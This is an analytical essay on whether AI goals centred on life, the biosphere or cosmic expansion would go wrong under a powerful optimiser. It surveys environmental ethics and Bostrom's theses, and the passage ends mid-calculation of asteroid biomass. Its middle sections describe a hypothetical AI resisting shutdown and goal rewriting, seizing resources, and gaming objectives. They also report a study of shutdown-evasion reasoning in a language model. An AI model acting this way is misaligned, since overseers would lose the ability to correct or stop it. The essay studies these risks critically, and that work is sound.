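# Failure modes of life-centred and cosmic-expansion goals for advanced AI

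## What these goals are and how a powerful optimiser treats a goal

Life-centred and cosmic-expansion goals are proposals about what advanced artificial intelligence (AI) should be for. Most work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the right things, aims for systems that do what people ask, what they intend, or what is good for them. Some writers want AI to serve something larger. The chemist Michael Mautner wants life to expand as far as possible in space and time, and the researcher Marcin Korecki has proposed an AI that serves the whole biosphere. Others advocate the survival of a culture. The online movement effective accelerationism (e/acc) and people at Elon Musk's company xAI advocate spreading intelligence or consciousness through the universe.

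A person judging such a goal can start by asking what the world would contain if an AI far more capable than people pursued it without limit. People who propose these goals tend to picture a green Earth with people living on it, or a galaxy full of thriving civilisations. The goal as they state it may fit that picture, but it may also fit worlds they would hate.

### Why look beyond human values

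There is no single set of human values to adopt. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, asks how to choose principles for AI when people hold competing conceptions of value, without some people imposing their views on the rest. He argues that copying what people already do will not settle the question, because people can be mistaken.

Humans have also treated other creatures badly. Peter Singer and colleagues, in *AI Alignment*, object that plans to make AI follow human intentions, preferences or values largely disregard non-human animals, which are the vast majority of beings with a claim to moral concern. An AI that faithfully copied present human preferences would copy the ones that sustain factory farming. Humans have damaged ecosystems too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Environmental Ethics* (2002) cites reviews in which nearly half of insect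 species face extinction, partly because of intensive farming, land clearing and pesticides.

Human values may also be parochial. In 1973, the Australian philosopher Richard Routley accused western ethics of "human chauvinism". *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) similarly argues that an AI system that learns its values from observed human behaviour also learns the human-centred bias. *Positive Alignment* (2026) calls a strictly human-centred idea of flourishing "increasingly untenable", now that there is evidence of complex mental capacities even in invertebrates.

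These are good reasons to doubt that present human preferences make a good target, but they do not yet favour any particular replacement. If the goal became "life", people would still have to write it down, and they disagree about which life matters and why. There is also an argument for keeping the goal centred on humanity. In *Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment*, Hou and Green (2023) build their target on what human beings need in order to exist, starting with survival, because a world without people would have nobody left to value anything. That may be a reason to put human survival first, but it gives us no reason to think that only beings who can value things have value themselves.

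### What matters for its own sake

Philosophers call the basic kind of value intrinsic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) explains it by repeatedly asking why something is good. Helping people in need is good because it is good that their needs be met, and that is good perhaps because it brings them pleasure. Eventually the only answer left is "it just is", and whatever is good in that way matters for its own sake.

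Environmental philosophers have put four different things at the centre of life-centred ethics, and an example shows how they differ. Suppose deer have multiplied in an old forest until they eat almost every seedling, so no young trees replace the dying ones. A logger wants to fell some of the old trees, and a warden wants to shoot half the deer.

Anthropocentrism is the view that only human beings matter for their own sake. On this view, the deer have no claim against being shot by the warden. The logger's wages count, as do the interests of the people who need timber, the walkers who love the place and the generations who will inherit it. This does not necessarily favour logging. Some philosophers hold that duties to people, properly understood, are enough to protect nature.

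Sentientism is the view that every being able to feel matters for its own sake, and nothing else does. On this view, the deer count as well as the logger. Being shot may hurt a deer, but so will starving if the herd eats all its food, so a sentientist has to compare the two. The trees matter only for the food, shelter and timber they provide. Singer, who defends a view of this kind, argues for equal consideration of interests rather than equal treatment, since a pig has a strong interest in avoiding pain but none in voting.

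A biocentrist extends moral concern to every living thing, whether or not it can feel. Paul Taylor, whose version of biocentrism is the best known, argued that each organism has a good of its own, the full development of its biological powers, even if it is unaware of this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Environmental Ethics* sets out his rules, under which the basic interests of other organisms outrank the trivial interests of people. A logger may fell a tree for firewood he needs to survive the winter, but not to help buy a second boat. Because deer and seedlings have equal standing, the warden cannot simply side with the seedlings.

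An ecocentrist would side with the warden, because ecocentrists hold that ecosystems, species or the biosphere as wholes matter for their own sake. Aldo Leopold, the American forester behind this tradition, judged acts by whether they tend to preserve the "integrity, stability, and beauty" of the biotic community. In 1980 J. Baird Callicott applied this standard to the same animal, the white-tailed deer, and concluded that killing one is a duty if the good of the whole requires it. Ecocentrism also allows the logger to continue, provided that the forest recovers.

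Each step outward has an intuition behind it and a drawback. The intuition for biocentrism comes from a thought experiment in which the last person alive, after all the animals have died, chops down the last tree of its species. Many people feel that this would be wrong, although it harms no sentient being. Critics reply that if a tree does not care about its fate, it is hard to see why anyone else should. Defenders answer that a cat can need worming without knowing it, so a thing can be good for a creature that does not want it. That is true, but worming improves the cat's experiences, and a tree has none. A virus also has a biological good, but hardly anyone thinks that HIV deserves help in achieving it.

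Ecocentrism has harsher implications. People also belong to the biotic community, and they damage it more than any other large animal does. If deer may be culled for the good of the whole, it seems to follow that people may be too, which is why the philosopher Tom Regan called the position "environmental fascism". Callicott later gave individuals intrinsic value too and ranked duties to closer communities, such as the human one, above duties to the wider community of nature. This protects people but somewhat weakens the theory, since it moves a good part of the way back to anthropocentrism.

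A proposal's label is a poor guide to the view it takes. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for "planet-centred" AI, extends moral concern to ecosystems and non-human life, but "as conditions for human flourishing". Taken literally, that phrase means forests have value because people need them.

### Respecting a value and promoting it

Two people can agree that life matters for its own sake but act on that belief differently. One respects life, so she does not destroy it and treats each living thing with care. The other promotes life, trying to bring about as much of it as possible. They behave alike most of the time, but only the second would destroy some life to produce more.

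Pettit (2000), in *Non-Consequentialism and Universalizability*, illustrates the contrast with two pacifists who both value non-violence. The first refuses to use violence, even if this means more violence in the world overall. The second wants as little violence as possible overall, and would therefore wage a war to end all wars. Similarly, someone who respects a forest leaves it standing, while someone who only wants as much forest as possible will burn it down if the ash can feed two more forests.

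For many values, respect seems to be what matters. T. M. Scanlon pointed out that a man who betrays a friend to gain several others does not show much regard for friendship. Hurka (2006), in *Value and Friendship*, thinks a believer in promotion can reply that a friend's happiness has more value from my point of view than a stranger's, because of our shared history, and that lying to her breaks a rule that holds whatever the results. This reply works by adding a point of view and a rule. A bare instruction to maximise the number of friendships in the world contains neither, so following it would still mean betraying the friend.

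Kant's claim that human dignity is a worth "above all price" raises a similar issue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on intrinsic value concludes that he was talking about how to treat people, not how much value they add to a total. If he had meant that rational beings have infinite value, any world with a few people in it would already be as good as a world can get, which Kant did not believe.

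Respect has its own difficulty, which is to explain why, if violence is so bad, someone should not commit one violent act to prevent five. Pettit argues that someone who refuses must say that her refusal is right relative to her but gives other people no reason to want it. He considers this a substantial objection, though not a decisive one. Most people accept this implication without noticing when they agree that a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five others with the organs. Robert Nozick calls such a rule a side constraint, which *Consequentializing Constraints* describes as an absolute limit on how agents may treat others. An agent may not break a side constraint even when doing so would serve its goal.

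People who say that AI should value life, culture or consciousness usually want it to treat these things with a good deal of respect, but they often write the goal as a quantity to increase.

### Objectives and maximisers

An objective is the goal that developers build or train an AI system to pursue, in a form that ranks outcomes from better to worse. A maximiser is an agent that always picks the available outcome that ranks highest on its objective. Since agents are rarely certain of what their actions will lead to, the usual mathematical version has the agent choose the action *a* with the greatest expected score,

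Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*),

where the sum runs over possible outcomes *o*, P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of an outcome if the agent takes the action, and U(*o*) is the score that the objective gives it.

Unless U has a built-in ceiling, no score is enough for the maximiser. If one plan scores 1,000,000 and another scores 1,000,001, it takes the second, however else they differ. Anything U leaves out has zero weight. If U counts only tonnes of wood, for example, a plan that kills every deer in the forest and yields one extra tonne beats a plan that spares them all.

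Engineers do build systems that resemble this idealisation. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Gabriel suspects that such systems will be easier to align with moral theories that tell an agent to maximise some good than with theories of rights. Engineers can try to keep a learning system within limits, but the most promising methods require them to specify every limit in advance, and even then the system tends to keep to the limits only approximately. If he is right, these methods make it easier to build a system that promotes a value than one that respects it.

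### What a maximiser does with a goal

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) examines what follows when such an agent is very capable. He begins with what he calls the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. That skill is as useful for counting the grains of sand on Boracay as for curing a disease.

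An agent could be highly intelligent and still not see that counting sand is pointless. Bostrom illustrates this with Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be a superb planner. Likewise, there may be moral truths that move anyone who fully grasps them, but an agent might plan brilliantly while lacking whatever it takes to grasp them. The thesis claims only that such agents are possible, but this is enough to show that a clever AI won't necessarily repair a badly stated goal.

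Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis concerns the means an AI would use to pursue its goal. Take an AI whose objective is to protect one forest for a thousand years. If someone switches it off next week, it can't protect the forest after that, so it has a reason to prevent the shutdown even if it has no fear of death. It also has a reason to resist having its objective rewritten, because it would then stop protecting the forest. Better technology would help it fight fire and disease. More land, energy and computers would help too, with no obvious point at which it would have enough. Bostrom argues that even an AI that cared only about its home planet would have reasons to harvest the resources of the cosmos, to build stronger defences and to run longer calculations about how best to use those resources. Even small gains would justify this expansion, because one self-copying space probe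 could start the whole process with few resources.

Even a modest goal can lead an AI to use all the resources it can reach. An AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips can make them and then keep checking that there really are 32. Each check is worth less than the one before, but if the AI values nothing else, a tiny gain in certainty is still the best use of everything it can reach. Bostrom adds that expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks efficient technology for gathering resources or has rivals of similar power.

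The argument does not assume that a machine wants to dominate, only that it has a goal and calculates how to reach it. The psychologist Steven Pinker's complaint that such stories project an alpha-male psychology onto machines therefore does not answer it. Thorstad (2026) makes a better objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Even if power would help an agent reach its goal, it does not follow that the agent will pursue power, let alone to the point of disempowering humanity. Agents have several goals, which limit how they pursue any one of them. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

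This point holds for most agents, but not for a maximiser with one narrow objective, which has no other goals to restrain it. It also applies less to life-spreading goals than to most others. For an AI looking for a cure for cancer, seizing a planet would be a means, and perhaps an excessive one. Bostrom remarks in passing that matter and energy "could be converted into life". If the objective is as much life as possible, seizing matter and converting it into life is the goal itself.

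Bostrom's remaining idea, which he calls perverse instantiation, is that an AI can meet a goal in a way its author never intended. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to his book *Superintelligence*, repeats his example of an AI that is asked to make people smile and does so by manipulating their facial muscles. A clever AI would know what the person meant, but it would still pursue smiles because that is the goal it was given. Small versions of this have already happened. Gabriel describes an AI agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners for points and looped in circles forever, scoring highly without finishing the race. Similarly, an AI told to maximise the number of trees could grow seedlings in very small pots, since these use the fewest resources per tree.

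Bostrom describes a related failure called infrastructure profusion, in which the AI puts most of the available resources into the machinery for reaching its goal, at humanity's expense. The endless paperclip checks are an example. One commenter on the reading guide objects that it would be enough to tell the AI to make the paperclips without otherwise disturbing the world, since an AI unable to follow the second part of that instruction could not follow the first either. This objection has some force if the AI takes instructions in ordinary language, but less if its goal is a score, because paperclips are easy to count and nobody has a good measure of the world going on as usual.

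### Why the extreme case is a test

Developers today use human judgement to train leading language models, rather than giving them one formula to maximise. Hou and Green list several of the methods in use: reinforcement learning from human feedback, which shapes the model with people's ratings of its answers; pretraining on records of human preferences; and Constitutional AI, which guides training with a written set of principles. Work on life-centred models also combines several aims. *Beyond the greenwash* (2026), which is about "bioaligned" models that would value living systems in themselves, examines a preference for outcomes that are good for human welfare, the biosphere and the AI's own continued capability all at once.

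There is some evidence that this mixture matters. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave the right moral reasons. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models at all, because they absorb human values from the text they learn from. This seems too strong. A refusal in conversation is weak evidence of how a system would act if it had the means to carry out such a plan, and *Beyond the greenwash* cites findings that further training can remove safe behaviour almost by accident.

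Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, gave one small open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, the same 76 tasks at each stage of its later training. Another AI model judged whether its answers contained reasoning of the kind Bostrom predicts, such as evading shutdown or hiding unwanted behaviour. After training on example answers, 25% of its responses contained such reasoning. The figure rose to 38% after training on preferences and 46% early in reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, then fell to 12% in the finished model. More optimisation therefore did not steadily increase power-seeking talk. The result covers only one model, and two AI judges agreed on only 69% of the answers on average. The model was also rewarded for correct answers, so the result is weak evidence about a system rewarded for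 increasing the amount of life.

None of this justifies predicting that an AI with a life-centred goal would behave like a pure maximiser, but the extreme case is still the right test of the goal itself. If a model asked to serve all life declines to harm people, its restraint may well come from the rest of its training, and a safeguard that is not part of the proposed goal should not count in that goal's favour.

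## Reading a life-centred proposal: what counts and what is to be done with it

Before testing a life-centred goal, a judge has to find out exactly what it is. Its noun and verb usually make most of this clear. The noun names what counts, which could be individual organisms, species, ecosystems, or the genetic patterns that organisms carry. The verb specifies what the AI should do about it, such as respect it, avoid harming it, preserve it or maximise it.

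Suppose the noun is coral. An AI told not to harm coral can leave the reef alone. An AI told to preserve coral has to step in when the reef declines, but has no reason to build a second one. An AI told to maximise coral will try to grow reefs wherever coral can grow, including in harbours.

The noun, which names what counts, matters just as much. *Bio-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Stellinga, Korenhof and Blok, 2025) describes COTSbot, an underwater drone that finds coral-eating crown-of-thorns starfish on the Great Barrier Reef and kills them by injection. If individual organisms count, each dead starfish is a loss to weigh against the coral it would have eaten. If the reef counts, the robot may be doing good. If only the genetic machinery that starfish and coral share counts, it is hard to see why it matters which of them survives.

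### Respecting life without counting it

The Alsatian doctor and theologian Albert Schweitzer started from the idea that he was "life which wills to live" among other life that also wills to live. *The Ethic of Reverence for Life*, an excerpt from his book *Civilization and Ethics*, describes a person who never asks how much a creature can feel. After rain, this person moves a stranded worm from the pavement to the grass. On summer evenings he works with the window shut, despite the stale air, so that insects don't burn their wings on his lamp. He will not even shatter an ice crystal, so Schweitzer's concern extends slightly beyond living things.

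Schweitzer knew that nobody can live without killing. A farmer may mow a thousand flowers to feed his cows, but he should not knock the head off one more for fun on the way home. A scientist who experiments on animals has to ask each time whether the sacrifice is necessary. But necessity gives little guidance when two creatures' needs conflict, as when a starfish feeds on coral. Schweitzer admitted that he had no answer, and called it a "painful enigma" how to revere life in a world where one creature survives at another's expense.

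Schweitzer's verb is harder to pin down because translations differ. In John Naish's, it is good to "maintain and cherish life". In the one quoted by Daily Philosophy's *Albert Schweitzer on the Reverence for Life*, good consists in "maintaining, assisting and enhancing life". People can cherish the life around them without wanting more of it, but an AI with the goal of enhancing life might never run out of things to do. Schweitzer did want active help. According to *The Philosophy of Reverence for Life*, he thought that the sage of Eastern religions, who withdraws to meditate and harms nothing, has not yet done any good. But his examples, such as rescuing a worm, all concern helping a creature that already exists. He also writes that natural forces destroy far more life every moment than kindness can save, and that this does not disturb his ethic. That would be hard to accept calmly if his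 goal were to increase the total amount of life.

The biocentrist Paul Taylor supplied the rules that Schweitzer lacked. Taylor's *The Ethics of Respect for Nature* (1981) set out a theory in three parts: an attitude of respect for nature, beliefs about the natural world that make the attitude fitting, and rules of conduct. He developed the theory in his book *Respect for Nature* (1986). According to *Extract 1* (2011), the theory holds that every organism, down to the microbe, has equal inherent worth. Species and ecosystems have no inherent worth of their own because Taylor held that only individuals are alive, as the teaching notes *Paul Taylor's "Respect for Nature" (i.e., Living Beings)* explain.

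Taylor's book lists four duties. Non-maleficence means not harming organisms. Non-interference means leaving wild organisms and their communities alone. Fidelity means not deceiving wild animals the way trappers and anglers do. Restitutive justice means making amends for harm one has done.

None of Taylor's four duties gives anyone a reason to bring more organisms into existence. Non-maleficence only forbids harm. Taylor did not want it to grow into a duty to help, since help would undermine the creatures' wildness, according to a second set of notes, *Duties and Priority Principles of Taylor's Biocentric Egalitarian Individualism*. Non-interference rules out managing wild nature even for its own good, so he would presumably have let the starfish eat the coral, unless human pollution had caused the outbreak. Fidelity forbids deceiving animals, so it applies only to animals that already exist.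 Restitution comes closest to requiring more life, because a builder who fells trees for a library might owe new trees of the same species. But restitution is limited to the damage done, so someone who has damaged nothing owes nothing. A lifeless planet has no organisms to harm, deceive or compensate, so the duties do not apply there.

People still have to eat and build, so Taylor added principles for conflicts:

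- **Self-defence:** people may protect their lives and basic health against dangerous organisms, by the least harmful method.
- **Proportionality:** nobody may kill for a purpose that treats other organisms as mere tools. Slaughtering elphants to make ivory piano keys fails this test.
- **Minimum wrong:** where the purpose is weighty and compatible with respect for nature, as with the library, the builder must choose the plan that fells the fewest trees.
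- **Distributive justice:** people must leave other organisms a fair share of the planet, such as some of the water in a river.
- **Restitutive justice:** people must compensate for the harm that remains.

Taylor based his case for vegetarianism on fair shares. He held that plants have the same worth as animals, but growing crops to feed livestock takes far more land than growing crops for people to eat directly.

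Some of this fits badly with his focus on individual organisms. A new oak does nothing for the oak that the builder felled. If planting it makes up for the felling, apparently the species or the wood counted rather than the tree. Another critic, Gene Spitler, objected that equal worth would make killing an insect as bad as killing a person. Taylor (1983), in *In Defense of Biocentrism*, answered that his outlook was still reasonable, and the library example suggests that he let human projects take priority fairly often. He could give a microbe the same worth as a person because he never added worth up. Abplanalp (2013), in *Respect for Nature*, a review of the reissued book, calls the theory deontological because it concerns what people owe each organism rather than how much good there is in total. An AI that kept the equal worth but dropped the duties, and added worth up instead, would find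 nearly all the value on Earth in microbes.

Aldo Leopold's land ethic centres on the community, which he widens to include "soils, waters, plants, and animals" (quoted in *Land Ethic*, 2009). Soil and water are not alive, so strictly speaking this is not a life-centred ethic. Individuals matter for what they contribute to the whole. In a longleaf pine forest, for example, an endangered red-cockaded woodpecker counts for far more than a deer, according to *Leopold's Land Ethic*. Leopold would probably have approved of COTSbot, a robot that kills coral-eating starfish, if the reef were in danger of collapse.

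Leopold (1949) argued for preservation. He accepted that people would go on altering and using the land, but he held that the land's members have a right to continue existing and, "at least in spots", to do so in a natural state. In *The Land Ethic*, he doubted that more than 5% of the 22,000 higher plants and animals native to Wisconsin had any economic use, but he thought the rest were "entitled to continuance" anyway. This is a modest demand, because a species that has a secure place on Earth does not also have to be established on other planets.

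Leopold also gave a reason for modesty. A conqueror assumes that he knows how the community works and which of its members are worthless, and "it always turns out that he knows neither". An advanced AI that scored ecosystems and rebuilt them to score higher would be acting as a conqueror, even if it knew far more ecology than any forester. The more capable it was, the more damage a mistake in the score would do. Stability alone would be a poor measure, for example, because a salt flat is very stable.

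### From kinship to as much life as possible

Michael Mautner goes much further in *Life-Centered Ethics, and the Human Future in Space* (2009). He argues from biology to a purpose for humanity, and from that purpose to filling space with life.

Mautner starts from the kinship of all living things. Every living cell has a membrane, runs on the same energy-carrying molecule and uses a common code to turn DNA into proteins, which help to copy the DNA. All life on Earth appears to have one ancestor. People share about half their genome with yeast and more than 90% with mice. Mautner thinks we also feel this kinship, since a cactus seems closer to us than a rock does. He adds that life is uniquely complex, and that it could not exist if the laws of physics were slightly different.

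He gets from kinship to purpose with a principle he calls observational equivalence, which holds that if two things are identical in everything one can observe, they are identical in fact. One of his examples is Alan Turing's test, in which a machine counts as intelligent if its conversation is indistinguishable from a person's. All organisms act as if they were trying to survive and reproduce. He says they need not be planning anything, but if they behave this way, survival and reproduction are in effect their purpose. Human beings are organisms, so they share this purpose, and he concludes that their purpose is to safeguard life and spread it.

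Mautner then distinguishes three kinds of ethics. In biocentric ethics, organisms, species and ecosystems have value. In biotic ethics, the value lies in the pattern underlying them, the cycle in which genes make proteins and proteins copy genes, so a species may disappear as long as the pattern continues. In panbiotic ethics, the same pattern has value, but the goal changes from keeping life going to maximising it in all the space and time that life can reach. Mautner proposes to measure the amount of life in kilogram-years of living mass, or BIOTA.

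The change of noun has some odd results. Mautner would accept future people with photosynthetic organs, and even organisms with new amino acids and new letters in their DNA, as long as genes and proteins still copied one another. He says humans would not be extinct if heavily altered descendants carried on our genes. But he does not count robots as alive, and he wants control to stay with "biological brains" that have an interest in continuing organic life. A developer who built an autonomous AI to carry out panbiotic ethics would therefore break one of Mautner's conditions.

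Mautner's argument from behaviour does not work. A river runs downhill as if it were trying to reach the sea, so by the same principle its purpose would be to reach the sea. Mautner can answer that rivers do not reproduce or evolve, but that difference does not explain why reproducing should give a thing a purpose when flowing does not.

Organisms behave as if they were trying to raise their own offspring, not to spread life in general. A fox, for example, kills rabbits to feed its cubs. Creatures that each favour their own offspring do not share an aim of maximising life.

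Humans fit Mautner's argument worst of all, since many use contraception or join monasteries. A commenter on the forum essay *The Superwisdom Thesis* suggests that people aim at happiness, which served in evolution as a proxy for reproduction. If observed behaviour is the evidence for life's purpose, human behaviour is evidence against the purpose Mautner infers. Even if everyone did have a drive to propagate, people could still ask whether to follow it, as they do with the drive to hit someone who insults them.

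Mautner partly concedes this when he writes that "all ethics are subjective", though he thinks science can give them a rational foundation. On the most charitable reading, then, the biology may inspire a person who feels kinship with everything alive to make its continuation her purpose. There is nothing wrong with that, but other people remain free to decline, and it gives nobody a reason to build the purpose into a machine that acts for all of them.

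He also makes a practical argument that does not depend on purposes in nature. People who can redesign living things can do it badly, and designs that cannot survive will vanish, so anyone who wants life to last must aim at its survival. This is a decent reason to establish life in more than one place, but it does not support the change of verb. If life on a hundred worlds makes extinction very unlikely, the billionth world adds almost no security, even though it adds a lot of living mass.

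His treatment of danger is less careful. He calls a threat to all life an "infinite risk" that no finite benefit can justify, so that even a small risk is unacceptable. This breaks a maximiser's expected-score calculation. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so a one-in-a-trillion danger is scored as exactly as bad as an even chance. Almost anything a powerful AI did, including doing nothing, would carry some tiny danger of this kind, so the AI would have no way to choose between its options.

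### AI that must not harm the biosphere

The academic proposals for AI mostly use gentler verbs than Mautner's. *Biospheric AI* (Korecki 2024, revised September 2025) defines the biosphere as all life on Earth, understood as mutually dependent. Its central thesis is that harming the biosphere harms humans. Korecki compares people to the organs of a body, which eventually suffer if the whole body does.

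Korecki defines harm to the biosphere as breaking its natural cycles, or destroying parts of it on a large scale, beyond their ability to regenerate. He does not count death alone as harm, because it is part of those cycles. He also offers two more exact definitions: a significant reduction in the biosphere's "future possibilities of becoming", and an overall fall in the number of living beings it can support. These two definitions can conflict. Replacing a rainforest with tanks of algae might well increase the number of living beings, and so not be harm under the second definition, even though most of what the forest could have become would be lost.

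Korecki's consequentialist argument, which he calls "explicitly anthropocentric", is that AI should not harm humans, that harming the biosphere harms humans, and that AI therefore should not harm the biosphere. The conclusion follows only if every harm to the biosphere harms humans, and the comparison with a body does not establish that. People do very well without an appendix. Draining a malarial marsh reduces the number of living things it can support but leaves the people nearby much better off. Korecki could reply that one marsh is too small to matter, and at the scale of the planet's oxygen or water he is surely right. But a great deal of actual damage falls between these two scales. Where people gain from such damage, this argument gives an AI no reason to protect the biosphere, because its only premise about value concerns humans.

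Korecki's other argument is deontological and has two branches. If the biosphere has moral rights, which he does not show, harming it or using it as a mere means is wrong whatever the results. If it has none, he applies Kant's test of whether one could want everybody to act in the same way. If everybody damaged the biosphere, they would destroy the conditions for human life and therefore for moral agents. He adds that we owe it to present and future generations to look after the biosphere. This second branch is again about people, so only the first makes the biosphere matter for its own sake. Korecki worries that the first branch contains no rule against harming people.

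The choice of verb is the best thing in the proposal. Korecki considers a fuller goal, the long-term flourishing of the whole biosphere, but doesn't adopt it because it is much easier to tell what damages the biosphere than what makes it flourish. He thinks it misguided to use AI to optimise the biosphere while people understand it so poorly, since helping one species can hurt another. He would rather have AI study it, for instance by decoding the calls of sperm whales, or represent ecosystems in legal disputes. He also imagines an AI whose body depends on natural cycles and decomposes at the end of its life, so that it would have no incentive to destroy the biosphere. But dependence is a weak safeguard, because humans damage the biosphere even though, by his own thesis, they depend on it completely.

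The effect of the rule also depends on how a developer writes it. "Do not harm the biosphere" can be a side constraint or an amount of harm to minimise. An AI under the constraint would refuse to plan an illegal logging operation, while an AI minimising harm would also have a reason to stop everyone else's logging, by whatever means work best. Korecki's wording suggests a constraint, but his count of living beings gives a developer the measure needed to write the rule as minimisation.

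Stellinga and colleagues want "bio-centred" AI. They would centre it on the sum of all the ecosystems that support life on Earth, without ranking any level above the others. They complain that people treat the biosphere as passive material. AI is itself made of such material. Mining the lithium for its batteries, for example, uses huge amounts of water and does lasting damage to the local ecosystem. They make the same complaint about "sustainable AI" because, they say, its supporters still see nature as a system for people to repair. They want developers to learn from nature instead, starting with three principles from the biomimicry writer Janine Benyus: nature runs on sunlight, recycles everything and makes use of limits.

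The proposal gives an AI no quantity to maximise, which removes one danger but leaves hard cases open. Its aversion to managing nature seems to count against COTSbot, while its concern for the wellbeing of ecosystems seems to count in favour of the robot. The proposal does not specify which should take priority.

*Position*, María Pérez-Ortiz's June 2026 paper on planet-centred AI, is more practical. Pérez-Ortiz wants developers to treat the limits of ecosystems as design constraints from the start. Self-driving cars show why. Smoother driving cuts a car's operating emissions by 21% on average, so a developer who measured only emissions from driving would report a success. But easier travel leads people to travel more, and once manufacturing and the extra journeys are included, self-driving electric cars may emit about 8% more greenhouse gas than electric cars with drivers.

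Pérez-Ortiz therefore rejects single scores. Developers would instead map a Pareto frontier, the set of options where no aim can improve without another getting worse, and people would debate which option to take. Operators would then watch the wider effects and withdraw the system if they turned out badly. This proposal is very far from a maximiser, but it is incomplete as a goal for an AI that acts alone, because the frontier doesn't determine which of the defensible options to take. For the AI to choose, someone would have to weight each aim, and those weights would define the objective to test.

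Pérez-Ortiz considers the objection that human-centred AI already covers all this, since a damaged planet hurts people. She replies that developers who look at nature only through its effects on people may notice trouble too late. That is a good reason to monitor the planet directly, but not to think it matters for its own sake. She also makes the testable claim that, in complex systems with feedback, AI optimised for narrow aims is more likely to increase instability than to reduce it. The cars illustrate the mechanism well, but *Position* does not include a proper test, which would compare AI built on her principles with ordinary AI.

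### Starting from an axiom

Writers on internet forums sometimes try to derive a goal for superintelligent AI from a single axiom, such as that a universe with carbon-based life is better than one without it. Most people would agree with this axiom, but it only compares universes that have such life with universes that don't, so it doesn't rank ours above one whose only inhabitant is a bacterium. Its supporters hope to derive kindness, courage and humour from it, although life existed for billions of years without any of these. To rank universes that contain life, someone has to say what should be done with it. Adding "the more the better" gives Mautner's goal, while adding "keep what there is" gives something closer to Leopold's.

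*Make Superintelligence Loving* relies on self-interest instead. Its author expects superintelligent AI to care about its own survival and hopes that it will come to identify with all life, since other living things could survive a catastrophe that destroyed the digital ones, as small mammals survived the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. One commenter objects that the outcome depends on what exactly the AI loves. People would probably be replaced by insects if it loves individuals, or by superintelligence if it loves cognitive capacity. The author answers that any definition would be too imprecise and would fade as the AI developed, so it is more useful to encourage early systems to think long term. That leaves no stated goal to judge. The appeal to self-interest does not protect people either, since bacteria deep in the rock would survive an asteroid better than we would.

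The forum post *A belief system for producing stable, life-safe, friendly beings* ranks all life by complexity, with superintelligence above humans and humans above animals, so an AI that accepted the ranking would put its own kind first. The goal in *Exploring non-anthropocentric aspects of AI existential safety* covers "all sentient beings". This includes conscious machines but excludes any plant that cannot feel, so the goal is sentientist rather than life-centred.

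### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | What counts | What to do with it | Does it call for more life? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schweitzer, *The Ethic of Reverence for Life* | Every living thing | Help it; injure it only when unavoidable | No, it concerns creatures that already exist |
| Taylor, respect for nature | Individual organisms, equally | Do not harm, interfere or deceive; make amends | No, except to repair damage |
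| Leopold, land ethic | The community, including soil and water | Preserve it | No |
| Mautner, biotic ethics | The gene and protein pattern | Keep it going | Only as much as survival needs |
| Mautner, panbiotic ethics | The gene and protein pattern | Maximise it | Yes, without limit |
| Korecki, minimal rule | The biosphere | Do not harm it | No, but a fall in numbers can count as harm |
| Korecki, fuller goal | The biosphere | Help it flourish | Unclear, since he does not define flourishing |
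| Stellinga and colleagues, bio-centred AI | All ecosystems that support life | Learn from them and stop exploiting them | No |
| *Position*, planet-centred AI | Ecosystems and human societies together | Stay within ecological limits; let people weigh the trade-offs | No |
| Axiom about carbon-based life | Carbon-based life | Not stated, beyond having some | No, one bacterium is enough |
| *Make Superintelligence Loving* | All life | Identify with it | Unclear |
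| *A belief system for producing stable, life-safe, friendly beings* | All life, ranked by complexity | Support it sustainably | Unclear |

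## Finding the world that scores highest

Mautner's panbiotic ethics is the only proposal in the table that clearly calls for more life without limit. It also comes with a formula, so anyone can work out which world it ranks highest. The same method works for other goals. It is to identify what the goal counts and what limits the amount, find the arrangement that produces the most within that limit, and then check what is missing from that arrangement.

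### Mautner's formula

BIOTA stands for Biomass Integrated Over Time Available. Mautner defines it as

BIOTA = ∫ B(*t*) d*t*,

where B(*t*) is the mass of everything alive at time *t*, and the integral runs over the habitable lifetime of the universe. In other words, you weigh everything alive each year and add up the results. Mautner (2005), in *Life in the Cosmological Future*, gives some small examples. A plant or animal weighing one kilogram adds one kilogram-year for every year it lives, and a 50 kg person who lives to 100 adds 5,000. A five-tonne tree adds as much in a single year as that person does in her whole life.

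The score depends only on the amount of biomass and how long it lasts. In a footnote to his 2009 paper, Mautner concludes that the maximum would come from "converting all matter to biomass" and making it last as long as possible. All matter includes the Moon, the Earth's crust and the books in every library. The paper in those books is dead matter, so it would add to the score only after organisms consumed it.

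### What the asteroids could become

Carbonaceous asteroids contain carbon, water and the nutrients that plants need, and Mautner estimates their total mass at 10²² kg. There is some experimental evidence that life could use them. *Astroecology, cosmo-ecology, and the future of life* (Mautner, 2014) describes growing algae and asparagus on extracts of similar meteorites.

The amount of life the asteroids could support depends on which nutrient runs out first, and on Mautner's figures that is nitrogen. A kilogram of the Murchison meteorite, which he takes as typical, contains about one gram of nitrogen. A kilogram of average living tissue, including its water, contains about 17 grams. A kilogram of asteroid therefore yields about 60 grams of life, and all the asteroids together yield 6 × 10²⁰ kg, roughly 600,000 times the mass of everything now alive on Earth. If none of it were lost during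 the five billion years the Sun has left in its present phase, the score would be

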